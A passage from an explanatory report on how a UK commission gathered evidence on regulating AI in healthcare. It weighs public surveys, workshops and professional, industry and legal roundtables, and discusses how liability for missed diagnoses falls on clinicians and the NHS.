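People chose whether to answer the questionnaire, which the government, the MHRA and members of the Commission publicised. The MHRA also supplied digital posters for healthcare settings. But somebody angry about the use of NHS data, or whose company has waited a year for a certificate, has much more reason to reply than somebody who is content. The finding that 77% of patients and the public called the rules loose therefore describes the people who replied, and a representative poll is a better guide to the whole country.

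The totals also depend on how many people from each group replied. Transparency is a convenient example. Of all respondents, 71% found the rules insufficient, but the figures for the four main groups were 83%, 66%, 64% and 54%. If each group counts equally, the result is

(83 + 66 + 64 + 54) ÷ 4 = 66.75,

or about 67%. The published total is higher probably because patients and the public, the least satisfied of the four, sent more responses than some of the others. It also includes charities, researchers and others outside these groups. Neither figure is the correct one. Equal weights would give industry as much influence on the total as patients, and somebody would have to justify that too.

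The choice makes little difference for transparency, because a majority of every group was dissatisfied, but it could reverse the result for data governance. If only industry and patients had responded, in a ratio of three to one, about 48% would have found the rules insufficient (three-quarters of 37% plus one-quarter of 82%), instead of the 61% that the MHRA found. The most reliable results are therefore those that hold within each group, such as the majorities who found the rules on safety, clinical evidence and surveillance insufficient. Even these could be skewed if dissatisfied people in every group were more likely to respond.

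Some respondents could also reach the commissioners through the working groups. At least 20 of the 82 organisations on those groups are also listed as respondents, including the Care Quality Commission, the RCGP, the Ada Lovelace Institute, Microsoft, Newton's Tree and the scribe company Heidi. Two of the experts who contributed to BCS's submission worked for IBM and Accenture, which both had seats on the Technology group.

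Twenty responses out of 761 would hardly change the percentages, but they could have more effect on the free-text answers, because an organisation with policy staff is likely to make better use of 500 words than a patient. Commissioners who heard a proposal from a working group and then read it in a response to the Call for Evidence might also have mistaken it for the view of two independent sources. The commissioners' discussions could also have influenced responses. The Professional Standards Authority, for instance, cited the minutes of their November meeting in its answer on liability.

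techUK prepared its submission partly through a roundtable with MHRA officials. In June, techUK (2026) matched six of the MHRA's ten key findings to its own positions and concluded that industry's priorities were "well represented" in the evidence. This is weak evidence that techUK had influenced the findings, which are general enough to match many submissions. Das-Gupta and Begley also thought that the findings validated many of their priorities, and the RCGP could have said much the same about several of them.

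Denniston and Hughes were cautious about the answers in their foreword to the summary. They wrote that people's views become "more nuanced" once they can explore real examples and practical trade-offs, as they could in other parts of the Commission's research, and that better governance, oversight or training might address some of the concerns better than national regulation would. Both points are reasonable, since few people can work out how AI should be regulated while filling in a web form. But the points also gave the commissioners grounds for setting aside answers that did not fit their plans, including those of the patients who wanted to replace the framework entirely.

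## What did patients and the public say when asked in other ways?

Most people in the UK accept AI in healthcare if a professional checks its work, and most would rather wait for good evidence than get a new tool quickly. The Commission found some version of these views in two large surveys, two sets of workshops, a public webinar and a review of earlier studies. These sources are a useful check on the Call for Evidence, because people with strong feelings about the rules were the most likely to respond to it. The results were less consistent on how lightly to regulate low-risk tools and on whether an AI tool must be able to explain its answers.

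### A survey of 8,000 people

The Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026) reports the larger survey, the third in a yearly series. The research company Censuswide questioned 8,000 members of the UK public aged 16 or over, and 2,027 NHS staff, between 30 July and 1 October 2025. The government announced the Commission in the last week of the fieldwork, so very few answers can have been a reaction to it.

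The share of the public who expected AI to improve the quality of care rose from 33% to 38% in a year, and most of the increase came from people in managerial and professional households. Another 19% expected AI to make care worse. In the lowest of the six socioeconomic groups, which consists mainly of casual workers and people who depend on benefits, only 22% expected an improvement and 28% expected worse care.

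More people supported using AI for administration than for patient care. For administrative uses, such as sending letters or planning staff rotas, 66% were in favour and 24% against. For patient care, such as diagnosing illness and recommending treatment, 54% were in favour and 33% against. Support for administrative uses had risen by five points in a year, while support for AI in patient care had not changed.

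The 66% is a poor guide to what people think of AI scribes. The MHRA also treats scribes in their basic form as administrative, but an invented diagnosis in a patient's record could do far more harm than a badly planned rota.

Although 54% of the public supported AI in patient care, only 32% agreed that it is safe to use for this purpose, while 23% disagreed and 45% had no view either way. At least 22% of the public must therefore have supported AI in patient care without agreeing that it is safe. Those views are consistent, because a person can favour AI reading scans once somebody has shown that it works. But quoting the 54% as a sign of confidence in today's products would overstate that confidence.

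NHS staff were much more positive, with 80% supporting AI in patient care and 61% agreeing that it is safe. Half thought AI was more accurate than a doctor at diagnosing illness, compared with 24% of the public. The staff sample includes clerical workers and healthcare assistants as well as doctors and nurses, so many of those who gave that answer do not diagnose patients. Staff had also become more critical of the technology they already use. The share who said that technology in general makes care worse rose from 6% to 19% in a year.

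In the most informative part of the survey, the Health Foundation described six uses of AI and asked people whether they would be happy for the NHS to adopt each one. It told half the sample that staff would check the AI's decisions, and the other half that nobody was meant to check them. Nobody saw both versions, so people could not adjust one answer to fit the other. When told that staff would check, 50% were happy for AI to choose a medicine or course of treatment for them, and 35% were not. Without a check, support fell markedly, most of all for diagnosis and treatment. The drop was slightly smaller than in 2024. People may be getting used to AI that works alone, but a small change over one year is weak evidence of this.

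The Health Foundation also made people choose which of two statements was more important when using AI in healthcare:

| Statement | Chose it | Alternative | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a lot of evidence that AI tools work | 72% | AI tools are available quickly | 28% |
| Strict rules and regulations are in place | 71% | Companies get encouragement to develop AI in the UK | 29% |
| A human checks the tool's output | 70% | People get test results as fast as possible | 30% |
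| AI tools are as accurate as possible | 50% | It is possible to explain the tool's results | 50% |
| People get health advice as fast as possible | 45% | People always get health advice from a person | 55% |

The 71% support for strict rules is awkward for a Commission whose mission included attracting investment, but the choices offered were crude. The Health Foundation partly acknowledges this, calling them "illustrative" and noting that good regulation might balance the two sides. Respondents could not answer "both", and the statements gave no quantities, so the results don't show whether someone who chose evidence over speed would wait three months or three years for a better cancer test.

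The last row also complicates the UK government's summary in June that the public "consistently" puts safety, evidence and human checks before speed or convenience. When asked about getting advice for themselves, 45% preferred quick advice to advice from a person. People in England were similarly divided about a proposed NHS App feature that would give AI-generated advice on non-urgent problems. Just under half (49%) would be happy to use it and 32% would not, whereas 76% would be happy to book hospital appointments through the app.

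Women, people aged 16 to 24 and people in the two lowest socioeconomic groups have been less positive in all three rounds. The age difference contradicts the common assumption that young people favour digital technology, and may be related to experience. In a separate poll that King's Health Partners (2026) reported in May, 18-to-24-year-olds who had used AI for health advice were the most likely to say it had harmed them, and a quarter said it had been bad for their mental health. Still, more people in that age group reported good effects than bad.

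### Why the smaller poll deserves more weight

In December 2025 Ipsos surveyed 2,214 people for the Health Foundation, just over a quarter of the number in the Censuswide survey. The Ipsos poll is still the better guide to the country as a whole because of how Ipsos recruited its respondents.

Censuswide used an online access panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys, and matched the sample to the 2021 Census by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic group. Matching gets the proportions right but doesn't ensure that the people sampled are typical of their groups. For example, a 70-year-old woman who fills in online surveys is probably more at ease with technology than a woman of the same age who never does. The results could therefore overstate how keen the public is on AI.

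The Health Foundation tried to correct for this by having 240 people at risk of digital exclusion interviewed by telephone. Each met at least two of three criteria: being 65 or over, having a household income under £25,000, and having no qualifications from after the age of 18. This was sensible, but they made up only 3% of the sample.

Ipsos's KnowledgePanel has over 25,000 members, whom the company recruited by choosing addresses at random and inviting the people who lived there. Chance decided who got an invitation, so statisticians can estimate how far a result is likely to be from the true figure. For a result near 50%, the usual 95% margin is

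1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 2,214) ≈ 0.021,

or about two percentage points in either direction, and somewhat more once weighting is taken into account. The same formula gives about one point for a sample of 8,000. But it assumes random selection, so for the online panel it leaves out any error that comes from who chose to join.

Random invitations do not remove self-selection altogether, because people can decline them. Ipsos' *Half of the public avoided seeking help from their GP*, which describes the method, gives a response rate of 51%. That rate presumably covers only the panel members Ipsos approached for this poll and leaves out people who had declined to join the panel. Ipsos weighted the answers by region, age and gender, education, ethnicity, local deprivation and the number of adults in the household.

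The Commission's leaders and the MHRA helped develop new questions on AI for this poll, so it was closer to their needs than the Censuswide survey. The UK government's June report describes the results without percentages. More than a quarter of respondents did not know where the NHS uses AI, and graduates knew more than people with less education. Respondents again found administrative uses the most acceptable, and consistently found triage and prioritisation, in which AI helps decide who gets care first, the least acceptable. Removing human oversight made every use less acceptable, and acceptability fell most for high-risk clinical uses.

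Many respondents wanted AI to be at least as safe as the best healthcare professionals, while a consistent minority thought it would never be safe enough. No amount of testing would satisfy that minority, which is a problem for a regulator. They might still accept the NHS's use of AI if they could choose a human instead, but offering that choice is a matter for hospitals and GP practices more than for device law.

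Respondents' priorities for regulation were patient safety, accountability and explainability, meaning that people can understand how a tool reached its result. They put less emphasis on innovation, speed and economic benefit. When asked about the NHS in general, the same respondents most often named easier GP appointments and better access to accident and emergency departments as priorities (36% each). Nearly half (48%) had delayed or avoided contacting their GP practice about a health concern in the past year. They wanted shorter waits but did not think that quicker regulation of AI was the way to get them. The uses of AI they liked least were triage and prioritisation, which are the most directly concerned with queues.

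Many people, particularly younger ones, were already using general chatbots for health advice in December, although respondents trusted chatbots much less than traditional sources. Trust rose significantly if the NHS or a health professional provided the AI. In the poll that King's Health Partners reported, a quarter of those who had used AI for health advice said they were waiting too long for NHS services. Some of the public's caution about official AI may therefore push people towards tools that nobody has checked.

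### The workshops in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff

Because surveys mostly record first thoughts, the Health Foundation also worked with Ipsos on three deliberative workshops in March and April 2026, to find out what people think after learning about the subject and debating it. Participants met in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff, with some of the discussion online. Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities for AI* gives the number of participants as 78, while the UK government's June report gives it as 75, perhaps because a few people dropped out between sessions.

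Experts briefed the participants, who then considered real examples of AI in healthcare and different ways to regulate it. According to the UK government, they worked through four questions:

- what the main aims of regulation should be;
- how to rank outcomes such as accuracy, speed and equity, and what to give up for each;
- what makes an approach to regulation seem trustworthy;
- which conditions and safeguards would give the public confidence.

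At the end they produced a set of principles for regulators.

Participants' highest priority was accuracy. They generally expected an AI tool to be at least as good as the clinician who would otherwise do the job, "given enough time in a real-world setting". This seems to mean a clinician who is not in a hurry, which is a demanding standard. Suppose an unhurried radiologist finds 90 of every 100 cancers, the same radiologist finds 80 at the end of a long shift, and an AI tool finds 85. The tool would not meet the participants' standard, even though it would find five more cancers than the tired radiologist.

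Other people do seem to take a doctor's tiredness into account when reminded of it. In a King's College London poll, 58% trusted a doctor more than AI to predict which patients were most at risk of a stroke. The figure fell to 45% when the question described the doctor as at the end of a long, busy shift. This bears on the 10 Year Health Plan's complaint that Britain demands perfection from new products, because people will want a stricter rule for AI if they compare it with an ideal doctor rather than the doctor they are likely to get.

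The participants wanted hospitals to use AI to support clinicians, not to replace them, and neither comparison quite fits that use. The useful test for such a tool is whether doctors do better with it than without it. A tool less accurate than a good radiologist could still help if it catches mistakes the radiologist makes, while a more accurate one could do little good if radiologists ignore it.

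Participants valued speed as a way to cut waiting times, but as a secondary benefit to pursue once regulators had ensured accuracy and human oversight. This is more definite than the survey result because it ranks the aims. It does not settle how much accuracy is enough, so a company and a patient group could both accept the ranking and still disagree about the threshold.

They also wanted rules in proportion to risk, with strict requirements for AI that takes part in diagnostic decisions and lighter ones for administrative tools, as long as every use remained under robust oversight. The Commission received the same message in terms somewhat friendlier to industry. The UK government's account mentions "more streamlined routes" for lower-risk tools but leaves out the condition that Ipsos attached. That condition matters for plain AI scribes because it is debatable whether a clinician's review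 and a hospital's own checks amount to "robust oversight".

Finally, participants wanted continuous monitoring after a tool goes into use, clear accountability, and regulators who could step in if problems emerged. After studying the subject for a few sessions, these members of the public had reached much the same view as the commissioners, who had agreed in January to put more weight on evidence gathered after sale. But the commissioners had also agreed to ask for less evidence before sale. Participants do not seem to have suggested this, and wanted assurance of accuracy as well as monitoring.

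The support for lighter rules on low-risk tools is some evidence for Denniston and Hughes's belief that discussion makes opinions more nuanced, since 71% in the survey had simply preferred strict rules to encouraging companies. But the surveys had already found that people distinguish between administrative and clinical AI, so part of the nuance predated the discussions. Discussion also does not seem to have made anyone more willing to trade safety for speed. Measuring how far it changed people's minds would require the same people's answers before and after the workshops.

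Thornton, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care*, combined the workshops with the polling and concluded that participants largely supported AI in healthcare, provided there were strong safeguards. They call the workshops "UK-wide", but none of the three places is in Scotland or Northern Ireland. The workshops had seventy-odd participants, too few for percentages to mean much, so their value lies in the reasons people gave and the order of their priorities.

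Representatives of the Commission helped to design the workshops, so the people who would receive the advice had a say in what the participants discussed. The representatives were also invited to observe each in-person discussion, where they could hear the arguments directly rather than rely on a summary. The Health Foundation published its report in September, the same month as the Commission's recommendations. The commissioners had seen an advance copy, but outsiders could not use the full findings while the recommendations were still in draft.

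### Twenty-six people whom polls tend to miss

The MHRA commissioned National Voices to speak to groups that ordinary deliberative research may underrepresent. National Voices' *Good regulation for AI in healthcare* reports the results. The 26 participants were 11 people aged 16 to 25, 9 unpaid carers and 6 people with a learning disability. National Voices held three two-hour online workshops in March 2026, which it ran jointly with the Association for Young People's Health, Carers UK and Learning Disability England. It adapted the sessions to each group's needs and paid the participants.

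The discussions used three examples: an AI scribe, an AI system for triage and booking, and a diagnostic tool. Participants were broadly supportive of AI, with safeguards. In every group they wanted information in plain language, evidence that the purpose of the AI was to improve care, the chance to speak to a person, and a way to opt out. The UK government's June report sets out how the groups differed on four trade-offs:

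| Trade-off | Young people | People with a learning disability | Unpaid carers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety or innovation | Feared "shortcuts" in a health service under pressure | Set firm limits on AI in high-stakes decisions and expected very few errors | Thought AI would miss emotional context, so human judgement was essential |
| Speed or scrutiny | Wanted governance in place before wide use | Wanted clear proof of safety, and said serious mistakes easily undermine trust | Wanted benchmarks, professional oversight and a way to stop a tool; disagreed on how much speed to give up |
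| Equity or efficiency | Wanted tests on different groups of people before use | Found services that are digital by default hard to use | Feared a two-tier system and wanted other routes into care |
| Transparency or commercial interests | Worried about undisclosed AI and private companies | Wanted simple explanations and a simple way to consent | Worried about data going to third parties or serving purposes beyond care |

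The row on equity adds the most to what the surveys found. Participants saw exclusion as dangerous to patients as well as unfair. For example, a man with a learning disability might have to describe severe stomach pain to an automated booking system. If he cannot find the words, the system may put him at the back of the queue, even though it is working as its maker intended. Testing the software's accuracy on well-written requests would not reveal the problem. An alternative route, such as a telephone line answered by a person, would help him more than a better algorithm.

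Explainability was one of the public's top priorities in the KnowledgePanel poll, but the National Voices participants cared more about who would be held responsible for harm than about how the technology worked. To "explain" can mean telling a patient that AI helped to read her scan, or showing which pixels led to the result. People with a learning disability asked for the first, in plain words, so a requirement for technical explanations would do little for them.

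Emma Rigby, chief executive of the Association for Young People's Health, told National Voices that people often assume the young are enthusiastic about "all things digital", but that the reality is more nuanced. The surveys support this. The young participants did, however, support using data to learn from an AI tool's errors, provided this did not give more people access to identifiable records. Monitoring might meet that condition if hospitals sent companies only totals.

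The groups were small, so the differences between them are tentative and need further study. Six people cannot represent everyone with a learning disability, and people already in contact with a charity may be more confident or better supported than others. National Voices held the sessions online so that people could join from familiar surroundings. This probably helped carers who could not leave home, but it made it hard for people without internet access to join, even though digital exclusion was one of the main subjects.

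### An hour of questions, and 32 earlier studies

The webinar was the most open of the exercises but provides the weakest evidence of opinion. The MHRA's *National AI Commission* (2026), the notice for the event, invited the public to put questions to the Commission's leaders from 9.30 to 10.30am on Wednesday 20 May. Of the 928 people who registered, 363 joined live. The panel received 180 questions, 79 in advance and 101 during the session. It answered several and kept the rest to inform the Commission's work.

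According to the UK government, the questions covered patient safety, bias and fairness, opting in or out, commercial access to patient data, and how regulators would oversee AI that changes after approval. They are a poor measure of support for AI, although the report infers from them that support varies with its use. Someone who asks who is liable for a misdiagnosis may favour AI, oppose it, or have a professional interest in the answer. The audience included charities and professional stakeholders as well as patients, and the weekday morning timing suited people who could attend as part of their job. The 180 questions are best used as a list of issues that any new framework will have to address.

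For a review of earlier research, Health Foundation researchers screened 503 papers on British attitudes to AI in healthcare in December 2025 and kept 32 original studies published since 2020. Most found that a majority of participants accepted AI, particularly as a support for health professionals. The most consistent condition was human oversight. Data security, equity, explanation and evidence that a tool works also mattered, though not in every study.

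The review has serious limits, which the June report acknowledges. The studies vary widely in quality, and many samples were small and unrepresentative. Few dealt directly with regulation. Most asked people about an imaginary AI tool rather than one they had encountered as patients. This matters because people may be stricter, or more relaxed, about an imaginary tool than about one that has helped to diagnose their stroke. Studies from 2020 to 2022 also came before chatbots such as ChatGPT were widely available, so "AI" would have meant something different to the people in them.

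Better evidence on patients' experience of AI in their own care would be hard to collect at present, because researchers would first have to tell many of them that it was being used. Every stroke unit in England already used AI to help interpret brain scans when the Commission began, yet more than a quarter of the public could not name anywhere that the NHS uses it.

### Where the answers agree, and who did not give any

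The strongest finding is that people want human oversight. It appears in a survey experiment, a random-sample poll, both sets of workshops and the review. The surveys show how common a view is and the workshops reveal people's reasons, so each method makes up for some of the other's weaknesses. Across these sources, people also found administrative AI more acceptable than AI in clinical decisions, and thought safety should generally come before speed.

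This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than the number of exercises suggests, because the Health Foundation was behind both surveys, the three-city workshops and the review, and the same ideas about oversight and trade-offs appear in all of them. A King's College London survey from outside the Commission's programme provides a partial check. It asked what should happen if an NHS-approved AI disagreed with a doctor's diagnosis, and 55% wanted a second doctor to review the case, while only 7% would follow the AI because it might be more accurate.

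It is less clear what people meant by oversight. Most survey respondents probably imagine a doctor looking carefully at the scan and then at the AI's answer. In a busy clinic, the doctor may just glance at the answer and agree. The public's support depends on this careful review, which a rule requiring only a clinician's sign-off would not guarantee.

The results differ most on how much explainability matters. Survey respondents split evenly between accurate tools and explainable ones, KnowledgePanel respondents put explainability near the top, workshop participants put accuracy first, and the National Voices groups wanted accountability more than technical detail. Different wording accounts for some of this, but it would still be rash to base a strict explainability rule on "what the public wants".

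Official summaries differ most from the evidence on speed. When the June reports came out, the MHRA listed among their key themes a balance between tight regulation and "being able to move at pace". That fairly describes the contributions as a whole, including those from companies, but not what the public said. The three-city participants ranked speed below accuracy and oversight, and about seven in ten survey respondents chose evidence, rules or human checks over the faster or more business-friendly alternative. Patients in the Call for Evidence, most of whom called the existing rules loose, were therefore less unusual than their self-selection might suggest, although neither survey repeated that question.

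Some people's views are missing from this evidence. Both surveys excluded children under 16, and no exercise focused on their parents, although AI tools will read children's scans too. Scotland made up 8% of the Censuswide sample and Northern Ireland 3%, but none of the three workshop cities was in either nation. The Health Foundation discusses differences by age, gender and class but not by ethnicity, an unfortunate omission because one of the main fears about AI is that it will work less well for some ethnic groups. Hughes wrote in her April post for the MHRA that the agency had consulted its own Patient and Public Community, but the June report has no section on what its members said.

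None of the exercises set out to find patients whom an AI tool had helped or harmed. Such patients would have been few and hard to identify, and some would not have known that a tool had affected them. But unlike people responding to an imagined case, they could have told the commissioners whether anyone had informed them about the tool, whether a complaint got an answer, and whether the professional who was supposed to check the result had done so.

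## What did clinicians, companies and lawyers tell the Commission?

Clinicians, companies and lawyers all told the Commission that doctors risk being blamed for the mistakes of AI tools they have little means of checking. As a remedy, companies preferred clearer guidance to new law, while lawyers, regulators and NHS bodies at a meeting favoured stronger duties for manufacturers and clearer contracts.

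They gave these views in three sets of closed discussions early in 2026:

| Participants | Date | Format | Size | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health professionals and their organisations | February to March | Two-hour online focus groups, run by the MHRA | 117 people from 31 organisations | AI in practice, under six set themes |
| Companies, mostly in healthcare AI | 2 February | Meeting at techUK's London office | 8 organisations | Post-market surveillance and liability |
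| Law firms, medical defence unions, universities, regulators, NHS representative bodies | 18 March | Meeting at the Ada Lovelace Institute | 18 organisations | Liability, discussed through one scenario |

The MHRA published a short summary of each meeting. It did not name the organisations that took part, attribute remarks or count how many people held a view, so "participants highlighted" could refer to everyone present or only two people. Summaries like these are good evidence that a problem exists. If one hospital manager explains that her trust cannot tell which version of a tool it was running in March, the problem is real whether or not anyone else mentions it. But the summaries cannot show how common a problem is, and eight companies that agreed might not have reached a consensus if two others had attended.

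The 117 professionals also represent fewer than 117 independent views, since on average almost four came from each organisation. In her April post for the MHRA, Hughes called them "clinicians and representatives", so some were probably there to give their organisation's position. The companies' meeting on 2 February may have been the roundtable that techUK used to prepare its written response to the Call for Evidence. If so, the companies' spoken and written evidence overlap heavily.

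### What the professionals added to the agenda

The MHRA chose the six themes for the professionals in advance:

- quality, safety and effectiveness;
- clinical judgement and professional autonomy;
- the relationship between patients and professionals;
- effects on the workforce, and liability;
- governance and safe deployment;
- continued safe use and post-market surveillance.

On the first theme, participants were very sceptical of tools that had shown only high accuracy or time savings in controlled settings. They wanted results from complicated and varied patients. On the last theme, they said that hospitals struggle to record near misses and to follow a tool's performance over time. If a pharmacist notices and corrects a wrong dose, for example, nobody files a report because the patient was not harmed, and a busier pharmacist may miss the same error later.

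The analysts separately listed concerns that did not fit the themes but had mattered a great deal in one session or had come up repeatedly. This list deserves some weight because the MHRA had not put these subjects on the agenda, although people in a group pick up ideas from one another.

One concern was automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output even when it is wrong. Participants thought people were more prone to it when they were short of time or believed that somebody in authority had approved the system. A good tool can also encourage it, because a doctor who has checked forty-nine answers and found them all right has less reason to check the fiftieth, which may be wrong. This makes it harder to meet the public's main condition for accepting AI, that a professional should check it.

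Participants also doubted that staff, especially inexperienced staff, would feel able to challenge a tool. If a hospital has bought a system and trained everyone to use it, a junior doctor who overrides it may have to justify the decision, but one who agrees with it will not. A doctor with doubts may therefore follow the system anyway, in which case the patient may get the wrong treatment and managers will not learn about the doubts.

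The third concern was that clinicians would lose skills. Experienced clinicians might get out of practice, and trainees might never see enough cases without AI help to learn from. Either would leave a hospital less able to cope when the system fails. It would also weaken oversight, since a radiologist who can no longer read scans well alone can do little to check the software that reads them. Participants described this as a long-term risk, and the discussions could not show how far it had already happened.

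Two of the other additions concerned gaps between organisations. Staff were unsure whether the existing rules covered general-purpose and generative AI tools. Staff in one part of the health service may also not know about a tool that another part has introduced, so a GP could act on a hospital letter without knowing that software had drafted it.

The professionals distinguished between accountability and legal liability, which the questionnaire had blurred. They expected to remain accountable for their decisions, meaning that they would have to explain and answer for them, but were unclear about who would be legally liable for any harm. They also complained that employers expected them to oversee AI without telling them when to use it or how to dispute its recommendations.

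A similar complaint came up at a separate online workshop for regulators, patients and other service users on 27 February 2026. According to Smith and Ives (2026), in *If clinicians could be held liable for AI errors*, participants feared that employers would press staff to use AI to save time and then fill that time with more patients, leaving too little time to check the AI. The Professional Standards Authority had commissioned the workshop from two University of Bristol academics and used the findings in its contributions to the Commission. The two sets of discussions probably drew on some of the same professional networks, so they support each other only moderately.

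### Why companies wanted products to keep logs

The eight organisations at techUK worked through practical scenarios. They thought one-off approval was unsuitable because AI products change after sale. They added that even an unchanged product may carry different risks in different hospitals, depending on the patients, the local data and how staff work. Some systems also give different answers to the same input, so passing a test once is a weaker guarantee for them than for a more consistent device such as a thermometer.

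They also thought that the current risk classes leave out much of what makes a product dangerous, such as how much it does on its own. For example, a triage tool's mistake is much more likely to reach a patient if the tool books appointments itself than if a nurse reads every request it sorts.

They argued against relying on clinicians' reports because these cannot reveal enough about how a system behaves. Some simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose the share of fractures missed by software that checks scans for broken bones rises from 10% to 15%. For a doctor who sees 20 fractures a month, the software's misses would rise from two to three, which nobody would notice. Across hospitals that together see 2,000 fractures a month, misses would rise from 200 to 300. Chance alone would rarely move that total by more than about 27, so anyone with the pooled figures would know that something had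 gone wrong.

The companies therefore suggested designing products to log their own activity. They wanted the logs to have a standard structure and incident reporting to be part of the electronic patient record, where staff already work. They considered the Yellow Card scheme a poor fit for AI because it assumes a conventional product. They were also interested in replacing static safety documents with a live model of a product's safety case, which would link each assumption to the current evidence for it.

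One of the companies' better ideas was that a log could also record what the clinician did, which responds to the professionals' worry about over-reliance. If doctors in one department accept 99.9% of the software's answers within two seconds, human oversight there has become a formality, and incident reports would not show it. But staff may not welcome such a log, because a lawyer could use a record that a doctor looked at a scan for two seconds to sue the doctor, even though a hospital could also use it to improve its staffing.

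Logging also has a technical limit. The software can record that it reported no fracture, but only the patient's later records can show that it missed one. Participants complained that NHS systems are fragmented and often cannot exchange data.

### Why companies preferred guidance to new law

The companies feared that clinicians would become "liability sinks", people who take the blame for errors that the technology and the wider system helped to cause. They still preferred clearer guidance to legal reform, and wanted the guidance to set out where product liability ends and clinical responsibility begins.

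The MHRA's summary gives no reason for this preference. The nearest published explanation is in techUK's submission, which warned that "fragmented liability fosters a pervasive fear environment" and asked the MHRA for more consistent guidance. If hospitals are refusing useful tools because their lawyers cannot tell them who would pay, guidance could help within months, while an Act of Parliament might take years.

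The companies also stood to benefit if the Commission chose guidance over legal reform. Existing law probably does not make suppliers of standalone software liable without proof of negligence. Reform might, while guidance would leave the law as it is. A company can sincerely want to protect doctors from unfair claims and still prefer that the NHS, rather than the company, pays compensation.

### How the cause of an injury gets lost

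The meeting at the Ada Lovelace Institute had five questions and one "anchor scenario", which involved updates to a system, a decline in its performance and pressure within an organisation to use it. The invented case below applies these elements to the fracture software.

1. In January a hospital installs the software, which an Approved Body has certified. It misses 10 of every 100 neck fractures.
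2. In March the supplier updates the model. The hospital receives a notice but few details.
3. In May the hospital buys a new scanner, whose images look slightly different. The software now misses 15 of every 100 fractures, and nobody has noticed.
4. In July managers who are short of radiologists tell the emergency department to use the software on all overnight scans.
5. In August a man falls off a ladder. The software reports no fracture, a junior doctor agrees and sends him home, and he loses the use of an arm.

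To win damages for negligence, the man must show that somebody who owed him a duty of care fell below the required standard, and that this probably caused his injury. If he blames the decline in the software's performance, he first needs to know which version was running that night and how well it was working. The supplier may have those details, but it is possible that nobody does. He then has to separate the effect of the update from that of the scanner, because the supplier was responsible for the update and the hospital for the scanner. The model's reasoning is opaque, so he cannot inspect it to find out why the model failed.

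Even perfect statistics might not be enough. Assume that the software still misses every fracture it would have missed in January, plus five more in every hundred. The chance that the decline accounts for this man's missed fracture is then

(15 − 10) ÷ 15 = 1/3.

A civil court requires proof that something is more likely than not, so a one-third probability would not be enough. Claims by each of the 15 patients with a missed fracture would fail for the same reason, even though the decline caused five of the misses. Running his scan through the January version could settle the question in his case, but only if the supplier had kept that version and the hospital had kept the scan in its original form.

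The pressure to use the tool also raises the question of whether the doctor would have seen the fracture with more time, or without software reporting that there was none. The supplier can argue that the software was only "decision support" and the doctor should have looked properly. The doctor can blame the managers, and the managers can cite the accuracy figures in the supplier's brochure. Few court cases show which of these arguments would succeed, and the matter is more complicated if the supplier is based abroad.

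The man's lawyer would probably avoid all this by arguing that the fracture is visible on the scan, that a competent doctor would have seen it, and that this doctor sent him home. That claim is far simpler and need not mention the software.

### Why the NHS pays and the clinician gets the blame

The participants in March concluded that, in practice, liability often falls on health professionals and that the NHS may bear most of the financial risk, while companies further up the supply chain escape it. Two legal publications since then support these conclusions.

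In July, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published the final version of its statement on AI, which the injury lawyers had cited in draft in January. According to *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), an article by the law firm Clyde & Co, the *Bolam* test still applies. Under this test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would have accepted what the doctor did. The test is difficult to apply to a new AI tool because medical opinion may not yet be settled on when to rely on it. The firm also concludes that NHS trusts using AI will have a "non-delegable" duty of care, meaning that a trust remains answerable to the patient even when it gives part of the work to somebody else.

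In guidance issued with the Commission's final report, NHS Resolution considers claims "far more likely" against the NHS organisation that treated the patient than against the developer or manufacturer. Its schemes pay for negligence by NHS staff, generally even if they used AI in a way their employer had not approved. A hospital doctor who trusted the fracture software would therefore be unlikely to pay the man's damages personally.

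"Liability sink" is thus a slightly misleading description of NHS clinicians, since the money comes mostly from the NHS. Clinicians can still be blamed, though, and may face a complaint, an investigation by their professional regulator or, in an extreme case, prosecution. Smith and Ives found in their legal analysis that a clinician who follows an incorrect AI output could be criminally accountable, because the clinician chose to follow it. NHS Resolution's schemes do not cover defence against criminal charges for gross negligence.

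Doctors may face an allegation of negligence if they reject a correct AI output, as well as if they accept an incorrect one. Mondaq's *Doctors Bots and the Buck* quotes Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims and complaints, as saying that clinicians "could be left in a bind".

The NHS can try to recover the cost of a claim from the manufacturer, but its success may depend on a contract signed years earlier. Participants in March said that contracts vary and that calling a product a decision support tool helps to keep responsibility with the clinician. NHS Resolution advises trusts to require adequate indemnity cover from the manufacturer and to agree how they would recover costs, because otherwise they may take on extra liability. It also warns that product liability law may not cover delayed harm, which matters for a screening tool whose mistakes could take years to discover.

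It also advises trusts to record which version of each tool is in use, how they monitor it for drift, and why clinicians followed or overrode its recommendations. The first two records would have helped in the case of the missed fracture. The third is more work for doctors, and a doctor with no time to check the software properly is unlikely to have time to write down their reasons.

All of this applies only if the patient makes a claim. Participants pointed out that patients may not know AI influenced their care, in which case they have no reason to ask for the software's records.

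### The legal analysis and the summer sessions

Participants in the roundtables described the problem well but did not agree on a solution, so the commissioners asked lawyers to analyse how existing UK law applies to AI in healthcare. The lawyers were to consider the roles of developers, manufacturers, healthcare providers and professionals, and how uncertainty about causation affects patients who seek compensation. The work was still under way in June 2026.

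That month the MHRA also began a series of sessions on professional liability with the Professional Standards Authority and CERSI-AI, the regulatory science centre that Denniston runs alongside chairing the Commission. The planned participants included professional regulators, defence organisations, and legal and ethical experts, but the organisers did not list patients or companies. That was reasonable for a discussion of professional standards, but it is hard to decide how much blame a doctor should take without also deciding how much the manufacturer should take.

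The MHRA does not appear to have published the legal analysis or a separate account of these sessions, so outsiders cannot check whether either informed the recommendations, as both were supposed to. The recommendations followed only three months later.

The Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement is the best public substitute, although it covers AI in general. The Master of the Rolls, one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, chairs the taskforce. According to *AI liability in healthcare* (O'Reilly, 2026), the taskforce had already confirmed that AI has no legal personality, so a patient cannot sue the software and some person or organisation must be legally responsible for it. O'Reilly also reports that Ian Jeffrey, the Law Society's chief executive, believes it must become easier to prove what caused an AI harm. The taskforce's statement cannot make this easier because it sets out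 existing law, which is part of the difficulty.

### Who should pay?

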